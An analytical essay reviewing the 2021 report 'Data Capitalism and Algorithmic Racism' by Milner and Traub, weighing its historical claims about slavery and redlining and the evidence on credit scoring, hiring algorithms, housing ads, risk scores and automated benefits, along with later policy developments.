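# "Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism": the 2021 report by Data for Black Lives and Demos

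## What is the report, and what does it argue?

In May 2021 the think tank Demos and the activist organisation Data for Black Lives published *Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism*, a report by Yeshimabeit Milner and Amy Traub on how companies and governments in the United States use data and how this affects racial inequality. Milner and Traub argue that firms gather data about people, sell it, and feed it to algorithms (sets of instructions for performing a task, here mostly computer programs) that sort people for jobs, loans and public benefits. They say this concentrates power in corporate hands and deepens inequality, and that the pattern goes back to slavery. The report synthesises other people's research and includes no original study, so its claims depend on the sources it cites.

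Milner and the mathematician Lucas Mason-Brown founded Data for Black Lives, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in November 2017. Its members are activists, organisers and mathematicians who want to use data science to make measurable changes in Black people's lives. Milner had earlier gathered data from 300 mothers in Miami to investigate why so many Black infants died there. Traub worked at Demos, which researches public policy. The project opened a new line of work for Demos on "economic democracy", meaning the power of Black and brown communities over economic decisions that affect them.

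The report followed a meeting in October 2019 and came out with a webinar on 19 May 2021. Traub's *What Are Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism?* describes the webinar. Milner moderated, connecting present-day surveillance to chattel slavery and explaining her call to "Abolish Big Data". Tracey Corder of the Action Center on Race and the Economy spoke about police surveillance, Erin Shields of the nonprofit MediaJustice about social media, and Traub about credit scores. Chris Smalls, a fired Amazon warehouse worker who was trying to organise a union, spoke from a car parked outside an Amazon facility.

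Data for Black Lives published a plain-language website, *What is Data Capitalism?*, alongside the report. Akina Younge, Deepra Yusuf, Elyse Voegeli and Jon Truong made it for people who would not read a policy paper, and tested it in 13 sessions with paid participants. The website replaces the report's policy proposals with three stories, about an app that scores Amazon's delivery drivers, racial filters in Facebook's advertising, and car insurance prices in Chicago. It is blunter than the report and inconsistent with it in places.

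The report starts with the core problem and its history, then covers the workplace, the consumer marketplace and the public sphere. Next, it presents four kinds of policy proposals and describes groups already fighting back. It ends with a glossary.

### The two terms

Milner and Traub define data capitalism as "an economic model built on the extraction and commodification of data", in which big data and algorithms are tools to concentrate power "in ways that dramatically increase inequality" along lines of race, class, gender and disability. In the main text, they say algorithmic racism occurs when big data practices "generate results that reproduce and spread racial disparities" and so shift power and control away from Black and brown people. This definition doesn't mention intention, but in the glossary they add that the practice may be intentional or not.

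Both versions of algorithmic racism therefore depend on results. If a company's hiring software screens out Black applicants at a higher rate and so takes opportunities from them, the term applies whatever the managers intended. The Data for Black Lives website defines algorithmic racism more narrowly, as something companies create, whereas the report also covers government decisions in criminal justice, education and public benefits. The website defines data capitalism more loosely, as all the ways companies use data to *preserve* an imbalance of power, whereas the report's definition requires a dramatic increase in inequality. A firm that uses data to keep a racial gap unchanged would meet only the website's definition.

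"Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism" uses the term "data capitalism" rather than "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economy built on watching people and predicting their behaviour. Milner and Traub argue that the central problem is the use of surveillance technology to reinforce existing disparities of power, rather than the technology itself. They describe pervasive watching, from phone location tracking to doorbell cameras, but they worry more that companies see the details of people's lives while the algorithms that judge those people stay secret and are hard for outsiders to challenge. Zuboff also writes about power, so the contrast is partly one of emphasis, but it affects which examples are central. Credit scores, which use rather old technology and fairly ordinary records of borrowing and repayment, are a main example for Traub but would be marginal in an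 account centred on surveillance.

The report includes rising inequality in its definition of data capitalism, so the claim that data capitalism increases inequality is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. If a lender collected enormous amounts of data, grew more powerful by it, and narrowed the gap between Black and white borrowers, it would not count as an example of data capitalism. This would do no harm if the report used the term only as a label for bad cases, but it also calls data capitalism the "underlying driver" of the troubles it lists. LeBaron Sims of Demos went further in MediaPost's *Report Charges Big Data Rooted In 'Algorithmic Racism'*, where he placed it at the root of American inequality. A cause has to be identifiable apart from its effect, so the better question is which practices in lending, hiring or policing fit the term, and answering it takes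 evidence about each practice.

The second difficulty is that Milner and Traub call racial inequality "a feature, not a bug" of data capitalism. In software, a bug is an unintended fault and a feature is something the makers put in deliberately, so the phrase is hard to reconcile with the glossary, which allows for unintended racism.

The two are compatible if we separate the programmer from the system. A programmer may have no thought of race, and the firm may still keep a program that produces racial disparities because the program is profitable and the people it harms cannot make the firm stop. But this reading needs evidence that firms profit from the disparity, or would lose money by removing it. One of the report's examples doesn't provide it. An employer who wanted staff to stay longer found that distance from work best predicted how long they stayed, and distance correlated with race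 because of residential segregation. The employer profits from low turnover, and a predictor unrelated to race would have served just as well, if one had existed, so "bug" seems the better word. Facebook's filters are a stronger case, since they let advertisers choose an audience by "ethnic affinity" and the sorting was part of what Facebook sold.

The website suggests another way to reconcile them by using the past tense when it says the racism of data capitalism "was intentional". On this view, people built racial hierarchy into American institutions on purpose, and today's algorithms pass it on whether or not anyone now means them to. I think this view is closest to what the report's argument needs, though the report never quite states it, and it makes the argument depend a good deal on the history.

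### Account books and management

"Data Capitalism and Algorithmic Racism" argues that slaveholders' account books treated people as data, and that those practices shaped modern management. It also argues that redlining maps made racial prejudice look scientific in the 1930s, and that ZIP codes carry that history into the data companies use now.

The first step is sound, and the main authority for it is the historian Caitlin Rosenthal, whom Milner and Traub cite. In *Accounting for Slavery*, Rosenthal (2018) used plantation records from the West Indies and the American South to show that planters recorded daily productivity, experimented with moving workers between crops, and combined rewards with the threat of brutal punishment. Rosenthal, a former management consultant, recalled in a Marketplace interview, *Author Caitlin Rosenthal on the role of slavery in the history of business* (2018),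 that she had compared plantation books with those of New England textile mills and found the Southern ones markedly more advanced. In the 1840s a planter named Thomas Affleck drew up a pre-printed account book with instructions for calculating how enslaved people gained or lost value as they grew, aged or suffered injury, and some were given a negative value. Planters also rated people as fractions of a "hand", which let them compare human beings as units of one commodity. A healthy man of 20 counted as a prime hand, and a breastfeeding mother or a child learning the work counted as a half or three quarters.

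The second step is more doubtful. The website's chapter on this history is titled "Slavery, the Origin Story", but Rosenthal writes in her book, in a passage quoted by a Cato Institute reviewer, "This is not an origins story." She found no simple path from slaveholders' paper spreadsheets to Microsoft Excel, and many businesspeople in different places were developing new data practices independently. She told Marketplace that she had at times expected to find the origin of modern management on a plantation, but never found "that one link". Southern planters corresponded with Northern manufacturers, and techniques travelled in both directions. One practice she does trace back to plantations is sending people elsewhere to train as managers, as when absentee owners in England sent their sons to the West Indies.

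Some of the confusion comes from how others have presented Rosenthal's work. The title of her Boston Review essay, *How Slavery Inspired Modern Business Management*, overstates her argument. The essay concerns scientific management, the movement to measure and raise workers' productivity. Its best-known advocate, Frederick Winslow Taylor, published his principles in 1911. Taylor and his associate Henry Gantt set workers tasks, but Rosenthal points out that neither man invented the task system. Under slavery, that system set a daily quota, sometimes with a cash bonus for exceeding it, while the rival gang system relied on constant supervision for a fixed period. This shows that planters used a similar system earlier, but not that Taylor or Gantt learned it from them. Gantt came from a slaveholding family in Maryland, while Taylor's family were abolitionists. In a review of Rosenthal's book,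 Hansen (2018) told readers to ignore publicity that presented it as being about how slavery inspired modern management.

The claim that modern management techniques descend from plantation slavery fails, at least on the source Milner and Traub chose. But plantation records do prove that careful measurement, sophisticated accounts and incentive pay can coexist with total domination, and can make it more profitable. The techniques did not restrain the people who used them, and better data did not protect the enslaved. This fits Milner and Traub's point that the distribution of power matters more than the technology. Rosenthal draws a similar lesson from her own findings. If managers now use techniques that slaveholders also used, she asks in The New Inquiry, "how much more careful do we need to be?" That question applies even if every modern manager reinvented the techniques from scratch.

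### The redlining maps

Redlining means marking neighbourhoods as bad credit risks, largely by race, so that lenders refuse their residents loans or charge them more. The famous maps came from the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that Congress created in June 1933 to buy troubled mortgages and refinance them on easier terms. The agency began its city survey in the late summer of 1935 and, as Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) recount in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC “Redlining” Maps*, drew maps for 239 cities between then and 1940. Milner and Traub wrongly date the maps to 1933. The error matters because the HOLC had made about 90 percent of its loans before the survey began, so the maps cannot have guided those loans.

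Local brokers and appraisers helped the agency grade each neighbourhood from A (green) to D (red). The survey forms included a question about the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families, and according to one description, an area in Tacoma, Washington, might have earned a C if Black and foreign families had not lived there. This is good support for the report's third step, because officials used a standard form to turn prejudice into a grade and a colour. Milner and Traub compare the effect to that of phrenology, the 19th-century practice of judging character from the shape of the skull, which also made racism seem scientific.

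The website's version is less accurate. It attributes the maps to banks and describes "good" neighbourhoods as white and "bad" ones as those where a Black person lived. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) found that in nine of the ten largest American cities, over 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in red zones, but 92 percent of the homeowners in those zones were white. Almost every Black neighbourhood was graded red, but so were a great many poor white ones.

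Data for Black Lives reports that 74 percent of redlined neighbourhoods are among the poorest today. That share would be high whether the maps caused later disadvantage or recorded disadvantage that was already there. Economists have tried to separate the two explanations.

Aaronson and his colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago took 149 of the maps and used census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare people living a few blocks apart on either side of a boundary. The two sides often differed before the maps were drawn, so they also looked at comparison boundaries, where the two sides differed in similar ways but the HOLC had drawn no line. The gaps grew more across the real boundaries than across the comparison ones. For 1950 to 1980, they estimate that the maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the difference between C and D neighbourhoods in homeownership and in the Black share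 of residents, and for 40 percent of the difference in house values. Along borders between B and C areas, where almost no Black people had lived, the maps account for about half of the gaps in homeownership and house values. Many of the effects fade after 1970, perhaps because of the fair housing and lending laws of 1968 to 1977.

Fishback and colleagues studied how the lines were drawn by matching almost 300,000 addresses across the 1930 and 1940 censuses. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were already 9 percent lower on the red side of the border between C and D, and the red side got worse over the decade. Within the red zones, Black neighbourhoods were worse off than white ones. They should have been better off if appraisers had marked them down only out of prejudice. The researchers estimate that racial bias in the mapmaking explains between 4 and 20 percent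 of the concentration of Black households in red zones. Most of those households lived deep inside neighbourhoods that met the agency's criteria for high risk anyway.

These percentages do not contradict one another, because one concerns why Black families ended up in the red zones and the other concerns what happened to those zones afterwards. The disagreement is over the comparison boundaries. If local appraisers could see which streets were declining in ways the census did not capture, then the boundaries they chose differed from the start from the similar-looking ones they passed over, and the map may not have caused the later gap. Aaronson and colleagues have a partial reply. The HOLC mapped only cities of 40,000 people or more, so they compared cities just above that threshold with cities just below it. Homeownership, house values and rents fell in the mapped cities relative to the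 unmapped ones, and no such difference appeared at made-up thresholds such as 25,000. This test does not depend on boundaries, but it covers only small cities.

### Who used the maps, and the agency that mattered more

The maps could do harm only if people saw them, so it also matters who had access. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, consider the evidence that private lenders had access extremely weak. The dispute rests on small pieces of evidence, such as a letter in which a Chicago real estate official told the director of the survey that he hoped to "borrow" a map while the director was not looking. Aaronson and colleagues cite the letter as a sign that maps got out, but it can also be read as a sign that the agency did not hand them out freely.

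The same team collected data on over 16,000 loans from land records in three cities to compare the HOLC with the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which began insuring private lenders' mortgages in 1934.

| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | Of these, to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
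| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

The counts of Black borrowers come from matching names to the census, which succeeded for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the loans, so a few may be missing, but far too few to explain the contrast between the two agencies. The HOLC, which drew the well-known redlining maps, lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers or above it, while the FHA shut them out from its first loans onward, before any HOLC map existed. The FHA's underwriting manual advised against insuring homes in areas that were racially mixed or might become so. Of the 25 exceptions in Baltimore, 11 were in Morgan Park, a well-off suburban-style neighbourhood whose deeds barred white residents. The FHA later destroyed its own maps, but the researchers found one of Greensboro in its archive, with an unexplained red pencil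 line across it and nearly every FHA-insured loan on one side. The paper appeared in the Journal of Urban Economics in 2024. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), the Chicago Fed's summary for general readers, concludes that the FHA's red lines were likely far more consequential than the HOLC's.

Research on the maps has continued. In *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues linked children in the 1940 census to their 1970s tax records and the 2000 census. In a conference version, *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Holc “Redlining” Maps on Children*, they reported that the maps reduced schooling, and that children from the lowest-graded areas had lower incomes and more poverty and disability later in life. The doubts about who saw the maps also apply to this research.

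The FHA is a better example for Milner and Traub's argument than the one they picked. It took block-by-block statistics that New Deal projects had compiled for more than 150 cities, turned them into risk ratings, and used those to decide who got cheap credit. The finding that mapmakers' bias explains so little of the red zones is less damaging to the report than it looks. Fishback and LaVoice's team argue that decades of discrimination in housing, work and schooling produced the conditions in Black neighbourhoods, which a fairly accurate survey then recorded as risk. Milner and Traub make the same complaint about algorithms trained on the records of an unequal society.

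### The ZIP code

In the last step, Milner and Traub also misdate the ZIP code, placing it in the early 20th century. The Post Office introduced it in 1963 to sort mail, a generation after the HOLC finished its maps, and no one designed it for redlining. It can still serve as a proxy variable, a measurable fact that stands in for another, because Americans of different races live in different places. That is true whichever agency or private practice did most to separate them. Aaronson and colleagues list restrictive covenants in deeds, zoning, highway building and the siting of public housing among the other forces, and segregation was already rising in the decades before 1930. When a company sets prices by ZIP code today, those prices reflect the combined effect of all these forces, and the HOLC's share of that effect is probably smaller than it was in 1970.

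## Does the evidence support its account of credit, hiring, housing, policing and public benefits?

A program can sort people by race without data on race by using other facts, such as ZIP code or distance from work. In a hiring example that Milner and Traub cite, distance from work was the best predictor of how long staff stayed. They took the example from *Help Wanted*, a 2018 study for the nonprofit Upturn in which Rieke and Bogen examined hiring software.

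Suppose 100 white people and 100 Black people apply to a call centre in a mostly white suburb. A hiring program recommends everyone who lives within five miles, which includes 60 of the white applicants but only 30 of the Black applicants. The program never uses race, so it treats two applicants from the same street identically, and deleting race from its data would change nothing. It may even predict accurately who will stay in the job, if people with short commutes do stay longer. Deleting distance as well may not close the gap, because a school or a former employer can also reveal roughly where someone lives.

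Milner and Traub leave out what the employer did next. In a footnote, Rieke and Bogen identify it as Xerox, working with a vendor called Evolv, and say the company removed the variable from its model, citing a newspaper article from September 2012. But eight months later, MIT Technology Review's *The Machine Readable Workforce* (2013) still called a short commute "a must" for Xerox's call-centre applicants, so it's unclear when the company dropped the variable, or how completely. If Xerox did drop it, the example shows that a firm can find a proxy and stop using it.

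### Credit scores

FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, publishes the five kinds of information it uses and their rough weights: payment history (35 percent), amounts owed (30 percent), length of credit history (15 percent), new credit (10 percent) and mix of credit types (10 percent). The list does not include race or income, and FICO keeps the formula secret. Milner and Traub object to the secrecy and to the racial gap in average scores, which they see as a continuing effect of past discrimination.

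The racial gap in credit scores is large. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average score was 719 for white Americans, 670 for Hispanic Americans and 621 for Black Americans on VantageScore 4.0, a competitor of FICO's score. The Black-white gap was 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. Parents' income doesn't account for it, since Black people from families at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people from families at the 25th.

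A gap in average scores doesn't show whether the same score reflects the same risk for everyone. If scores exaggerated the risk of lending to Black people, Black borrowers would repay more often than white borrowers with the same score. Bakker and colleagues found the opposite. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47 percent of white borrowers and 39 percent of Asian borrowers. VantageScore's researchers had reported no such difference in 2022, but they had guessed people's race from ZIP codes. Bakker's team reproduced that result and attributed the difference between the studies mainly to the guessed race data.

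This doesn't make the scores fair to each individual. The team found that Black borrowers had started with lower scores than white borrowers with the same later repayment record. A Black borrower who would go on to pay on time therefore tended to look riskier than a white borrower who would do the same.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied another kind of error, imprecise scores. They had credit data on 50 million people and, as Stanford HAI explains, estimated whether rejected mortgage applicants would have defaulted by looking at how they had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. Scores were less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers. A short credit history puts reliable and unreliable borrowers in the same score band, which hurts the reliable ones. The average prediction for the band can still be right. Among mortgage applicants, a narrower group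 than Bakker's, Blattner and Nelson did not find that people of different races with equal scores had different risks. They attributed the imprecision more to thin credit files than to the scoring formula, and estimated that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. This is awkward for Milner and Traub, since the obvious remedy for a thin file is to collect more data.

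It is harder to establish whether scores add to past disadvantage. They do affect what people pay. Hendren, Bakker and colleagues (2025), summarising an earlier version of the same research, linked lower scores to higher interest rates, lower credit limits and more use of expensive lenders. Low scores also last. Bakker's team sorted people aged 23 to 30 into fifths by their 2008 scores, and over the next 12 years the gap between the second and fourth fifths shrank only from 134 points to 122. Bad scores may have kept the gap wide by causing further missed payments, but it could also have lasted because the original causes of missed payments persisted.

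Those causes appear early. By age 30, 73 percent of Black people had fallen at least 90 days behind on a bill or debt, compared with 36 percent of white people. The most common source was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills. Income explained only about 15 percent of the difference, and income and wealth together explained at most a third. A parent's credit score also explained about a third, even after the researchers accounted for both generations' income and wealth. Disadvantage passes from parents to children, as Milner and Traub argue, but much of it shows up in credit files before a low score has had long to do damage. Publishing FICO's formula would help people contest errors but would not close most of the gap.

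Car insurance is a better example of how race affects prices through geography. In 2017 ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared premiums with insurers' payouts in four states and found that some insurers charged more in minority ZIP codes than in other areas with similar payouts. One Chicago resident featured on the Data for Black Lives website paid Geico $190.69 a month in mostly Black East Garfield Park, while another driver paid $54.67 in whiter Lakeview, where vehicle crime was higher.

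### Monitoring and hiring

Apart from the commuting example, Milner and Traub write little about hiring. They focus more on people who already have jobs, above all in Amazon's warehouses, where software tracks each worker's pace, and in gig work, where an app assigns tasks and sets pay. Gig companies pioneered this kind of management, according to WorkRise, a research network on the labour market, and the amount of data employers collect grew faster during the pandemic.

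The Data for Black Lives website describes Mentor, an app that Amazon's delivery drivers had to keep running on their phones. It scored them on criteria they did not know, and drivers complained that it marked them down for an incoming call even if they didn't pick up. They said they could lose shifts, bonuses and the better routes because of a low score. These are workers' accounts, not measurements, but they are good evidence that drivers could not question the system. The racial claim depends on who does the work, which the website says is predominantly Black and brown people. An app that scored every driver by the same standard would still shift power away from these workers, which is enough to meet the report's definition of algorithmic racism. That doesn't mean Mentor gave Black drivers lower scores than white drivers for the same driving.

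Hiring software has since become the better-documented case. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. It then used the model to determine whether to recommend each applicant.

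Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio, 0.90, passes the federal "four-fifths" test, under which regulators look for adverse impact when a group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. But the federal guidelines apply the test to each job separately. When the researchers did this, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 0.5 percent failed it for white applicants. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications went to positions that failed. The games contained no overt sign of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

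This evidence is limited because only 40 percent of applicants had reported their race and the researchers did not test whether the games predict performance at work. If the games do predict it, an employer might be able to justify the disparity.

Another of their findings bears on Milner and Traub's claim about concentrated power. Pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for other employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, the researchers found no such excess. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can try another firm, but for someone rejected by Pymetrics' models, the next firm might use Pymetrics too.

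None of this proves that software is worse than the managers it replaces. Rieke and Bogen cite a review of field experiments in which white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants. *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2004) studied a retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a test. Minority applicants scored lower on the test, but the change had no measurable effect on minority hiring. This can happen if the informal screening had already disadvantaged them to a similar degree.

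Audits of language models that read résumés have found racial bias in opposite directions, so an employer can't infer from one model how another will behave. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that match résumés to job descriptions, and found that they favoured white-associated names in 85 percent of comparisons and Black-associated names in 9 percent. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) gave chat models more realistic hiring instructions, including details about the company, and found that the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates.

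American courts have not yet decided whether such hiring tools discriminate. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In 2026 a judge let claims under California law go ahead, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The plaintiffs now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability.

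Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and also asked the judge to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each of its more than 11,500 customers turns on and configures the features itself, and that applicants to different employers therefore have no common complaint. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) says the hearing on the classes is in March 2027.

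### Housing

Rieke and Bogen note that Facebook used a similar defence in one of the early lawsuits over its advertising filters, arguing that any discrimination was the work of unnamed advertisers. In March 2019 the Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act, the 1968 law against discrimination in housing. It objected to the filters and to the system that chose which users within an advertiser's audience would see an ad. Facebook could hardly blame advertisers for that system. Upturn had told a court in 2018 that Facebook "independently directs housing ads" according to users' protected characteristics.

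Facebook had settled with civil rights groups and other plaintiffs nine days before the charge. Data for Black Lives reports that it agreed to stop advertisers filtering by race, gender or age. The settlement covered only ads for housing, jobs and credit, but for those ads it also barred targeting by ZIP code, so both sides had recognised that other data could stand in for race. The government's complaint about delivery, meaning how Facebook's own system chose who saw an ad, took longer to resolve. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the Justice Department and agreed to build a system that would bring the audience that saw a housing ad closer in race and sex to the audience eligible to see it. Milner and Traub's Facebook example is therefore sound. The delivery problem outlasted the filters and fits their argument about algorithms better, because it could occur without any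 advertiser intending to discriminate.

Later cases have concerned the scores landlords buy to screen tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, sued the screening company SafeRent in 2022 after a landlord turned her down. Her lawyers argued that SafeRent counted debts unrelated to rent in its score but not the voucher, which guaranteed that the government would pay much of the rent, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants most. No court ruled on whether SafeRent had discriminated, and the company admitted no wrongdoing, but in 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders unless outside experts had validated the score.

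### Risk scores and the courts

Milner and Traub's account of criminal justice relies on *Machine Bias*, a 2016 ProPublica investigation, and misdescribes it in two ways. They treat COMPAS as a company, but it is a questionnaire and scoring program that a company then called Northpointe sold to courts. They also present the finding as a comparison of criminal sentences, when ProPublica compared risk scores with what defendants later did. Judges could see the scores, but ProPublica's statistics did not measure whether anyone served longer because of them.

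COMPAS has no question about race. Its questions include whether people live with friends and how often they feel bored, according to Brookings' *Digital footprints and job matching*. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced a new charge within two years. Among those who did not, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

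Northpointe replied that its flags were about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended. Both sides' numbers were correct, and the table uses two invented groups to show how this can happen. In each group, the score flags 60 percent of the people who reoffend, and 60 percent of its flags are right.

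| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 120 |
| All flags | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more flags, and two fifths of those flags are wrong. Those mistakes then fall on a smaller number of people who stay out of trouble. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the relation into a formula in 2017. If *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of flags that are right and *t* the share of reoffenders flagged, then

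false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot have the same false positive rate in both groups while also matching on the share of flagged people who reoffend and the share of reoffenders it flags. Someone has to choose which of these to equalise, and a better program won't remove that choice. In Broward County, about 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders (72 percent against 52), which further widened the gap in false positive rates.

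The unequal error rates are therefore not enough to prove that COMPAS was badly made or that its makers were prejudiced, but they still harm people who did nothing further wrong. Milner and Traub's argument about the data is stronger. "Reoffending" here means a new criminal charge. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rate for Black people is too high, and a score that matches it is wrong about behaviour. How much of the difference arose this way cannot be determined from the Broward records, because they contain only the people whom police caught.

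### Public benefits

In 2006 Indiana signed a contract with IBM to automate eligibility decisions for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance. Call centres and online forms replaced local caseworkers who knew their clients. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes the results in *Automating Inequality* (2018). The system treated a missing document or a missed phone call as a "failure to cooperate", often without telling applicants what was missing. They lost their benefits whether the mistake was theirs or the contractor's. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54 percent more than in the previous three years. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009.

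Some of those applicants would have failed under the old rules, and a weakening economy may have brought in more applications by 2008, so automation may not account for the whole rise. Even so, this is the report's clearest example of people losing something essential to a system they could not examine or challenge. Milner and Traub do not break down the denials by race, so the Indiana case is much better evidence of unaccountable power than of racial disparity.

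## What did the report recommend, and what has been done?

Milner and Traub start from the premise that giving people more control over their data will not correct an imbalance of power. Even if a food-stamp applicant in Indiana had owned every record about herself, she would still have had to hand them over to get benefits. The report surveys options without committing to a single programme.

Another reason to doubt individual control is that data about one person is often data about others. The Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for a data economy that users control, points out in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (2025) that someone who uploads DNA to a genealogy site exposes relatives who never agreed to it. Prediction can affect strangers too. If most of a lender's customers share their records, the lender can learn how people of a given age and address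 tend to repay, and apply that to an applicant who has revealed only her age and address. The institute concludes that groups have to decide together how others may use their data.

The report groups its options into four approaches. Transparency measures would require companies and public agencies to disclose which algorithms they use and how they work. Regulation would ban or limit particular uses of data. Structural change would alter the size and ownership of the companies, and governance would put data under collective control.

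Milner and Traub think transparency and regulation are needed but don't go far enough. A rejected applicant may learn why a program turned her down and still have no way to change it. A regulator can punish a company for one practice, but the company still has the same reasons to find another. Traub made this argument about credit bureaus when she testified to Congress in June 2021. She said in *A Biased, Broken System* that regulators will always be "playing a game of catch up" unless Congress changes the structure of the industry.

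### Disclosure and impact assessments

Milner and Traub look to the Algorithmic Accountability Act for impact assessments, which study how a system affects the people it judges and whether some groups fare worse. The current Senate bill, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to require companies to carry out these assessments. Milner and Traub misdescribe the Act by saying the FTC would carry them out itself.

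The difference affects who gains power. The FTC would gain some power over companies, but the companies would design the tests of their own products, and the people being scored would gain little directly. A company could also choose a comparison that makes its product look better, as pymetrics could have done by testing all jobs together instead of each one separately.

Democrats have introduced versions of the bill since 2019. Senator Ron Wyden and seven colleagues introduced the latest in June 2025, and a House version followed in September. The House bill has 31 sponsors, all Democrats. LegiScan, which tracks legislation, listed no action on either bill after its referral to committee, as of September 2026 for the Senate bill and August 2026 for the House bill. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

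Some transparency rules would go further and require companies to explain individual decisions. This could rule out the most accurate models, if nobody can explain them, and slow the development of new ones. Milner and Traub accept both drawbacks. Their position is easy to defend for public benefits, given Indiana's unexplained denials. It is harder to defend for credit, because imprecise scores hurt reliable borrowers with little credit history, who might include some of the people Milner and Traub want to protect.

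States have done more than Congress. Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence required companies that use it in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing or insurance to assess its impact, notify the people affected, and let them appeal to a human where feasible. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to the end of June 2026, to allow time to rewrite it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he singled out Colorado's law in the order.

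In September 2025, California's privacy agency completed rules for businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions. By January 2027, these businesses must tell people when they use it, explain it on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out. Milner and Traub distrust individual controls like the opt-out, and a job applicant may reasonably fear that opting out will count against her. A separate set of California rules, in force since October 2025, doesn't depend on each applicant making a choice. It confirms that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and requires employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

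### Bans, taxes and employee status

A ban on facial recognition would take a tool away from the police and so give residents some power over them. Making the technology more accurate would not, because police could still use a system that never mistook one Black man for another to identify everybody at a protest.

San Francisco barred its city agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition in 2019, two years before the report. Congress has not passed a bill to suspend federal use, and some local restrictions have weakened. Virginia, for example, tightly restricted local police use in 2021 and loosened the law a year later. In December 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after finding that its system produced more false matches in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas than in mostly white ones.

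Milner and Traub also raise the idea of banning or taxing targeted advertising. A ban would give users power over platforms by removing a main reason to track people, and would stop advertisers and platforms from choosing an audience person by person, as Facebook's filters and delivery system did. It would not remove every proxy for race, since a landlord could still advertise only on websites with mostly white readers.

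A tax would leave the practice legal but make it less profitable, and would raise money for the state. In February 2021, Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising for companies with worldwide revenue of at least $100 million. But it applies to all digital advertising, so companies don't avoid it by giving up tracking. Companies have fought the tax in court, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down its ban on listing the tax as a separate charge on customers' bills.

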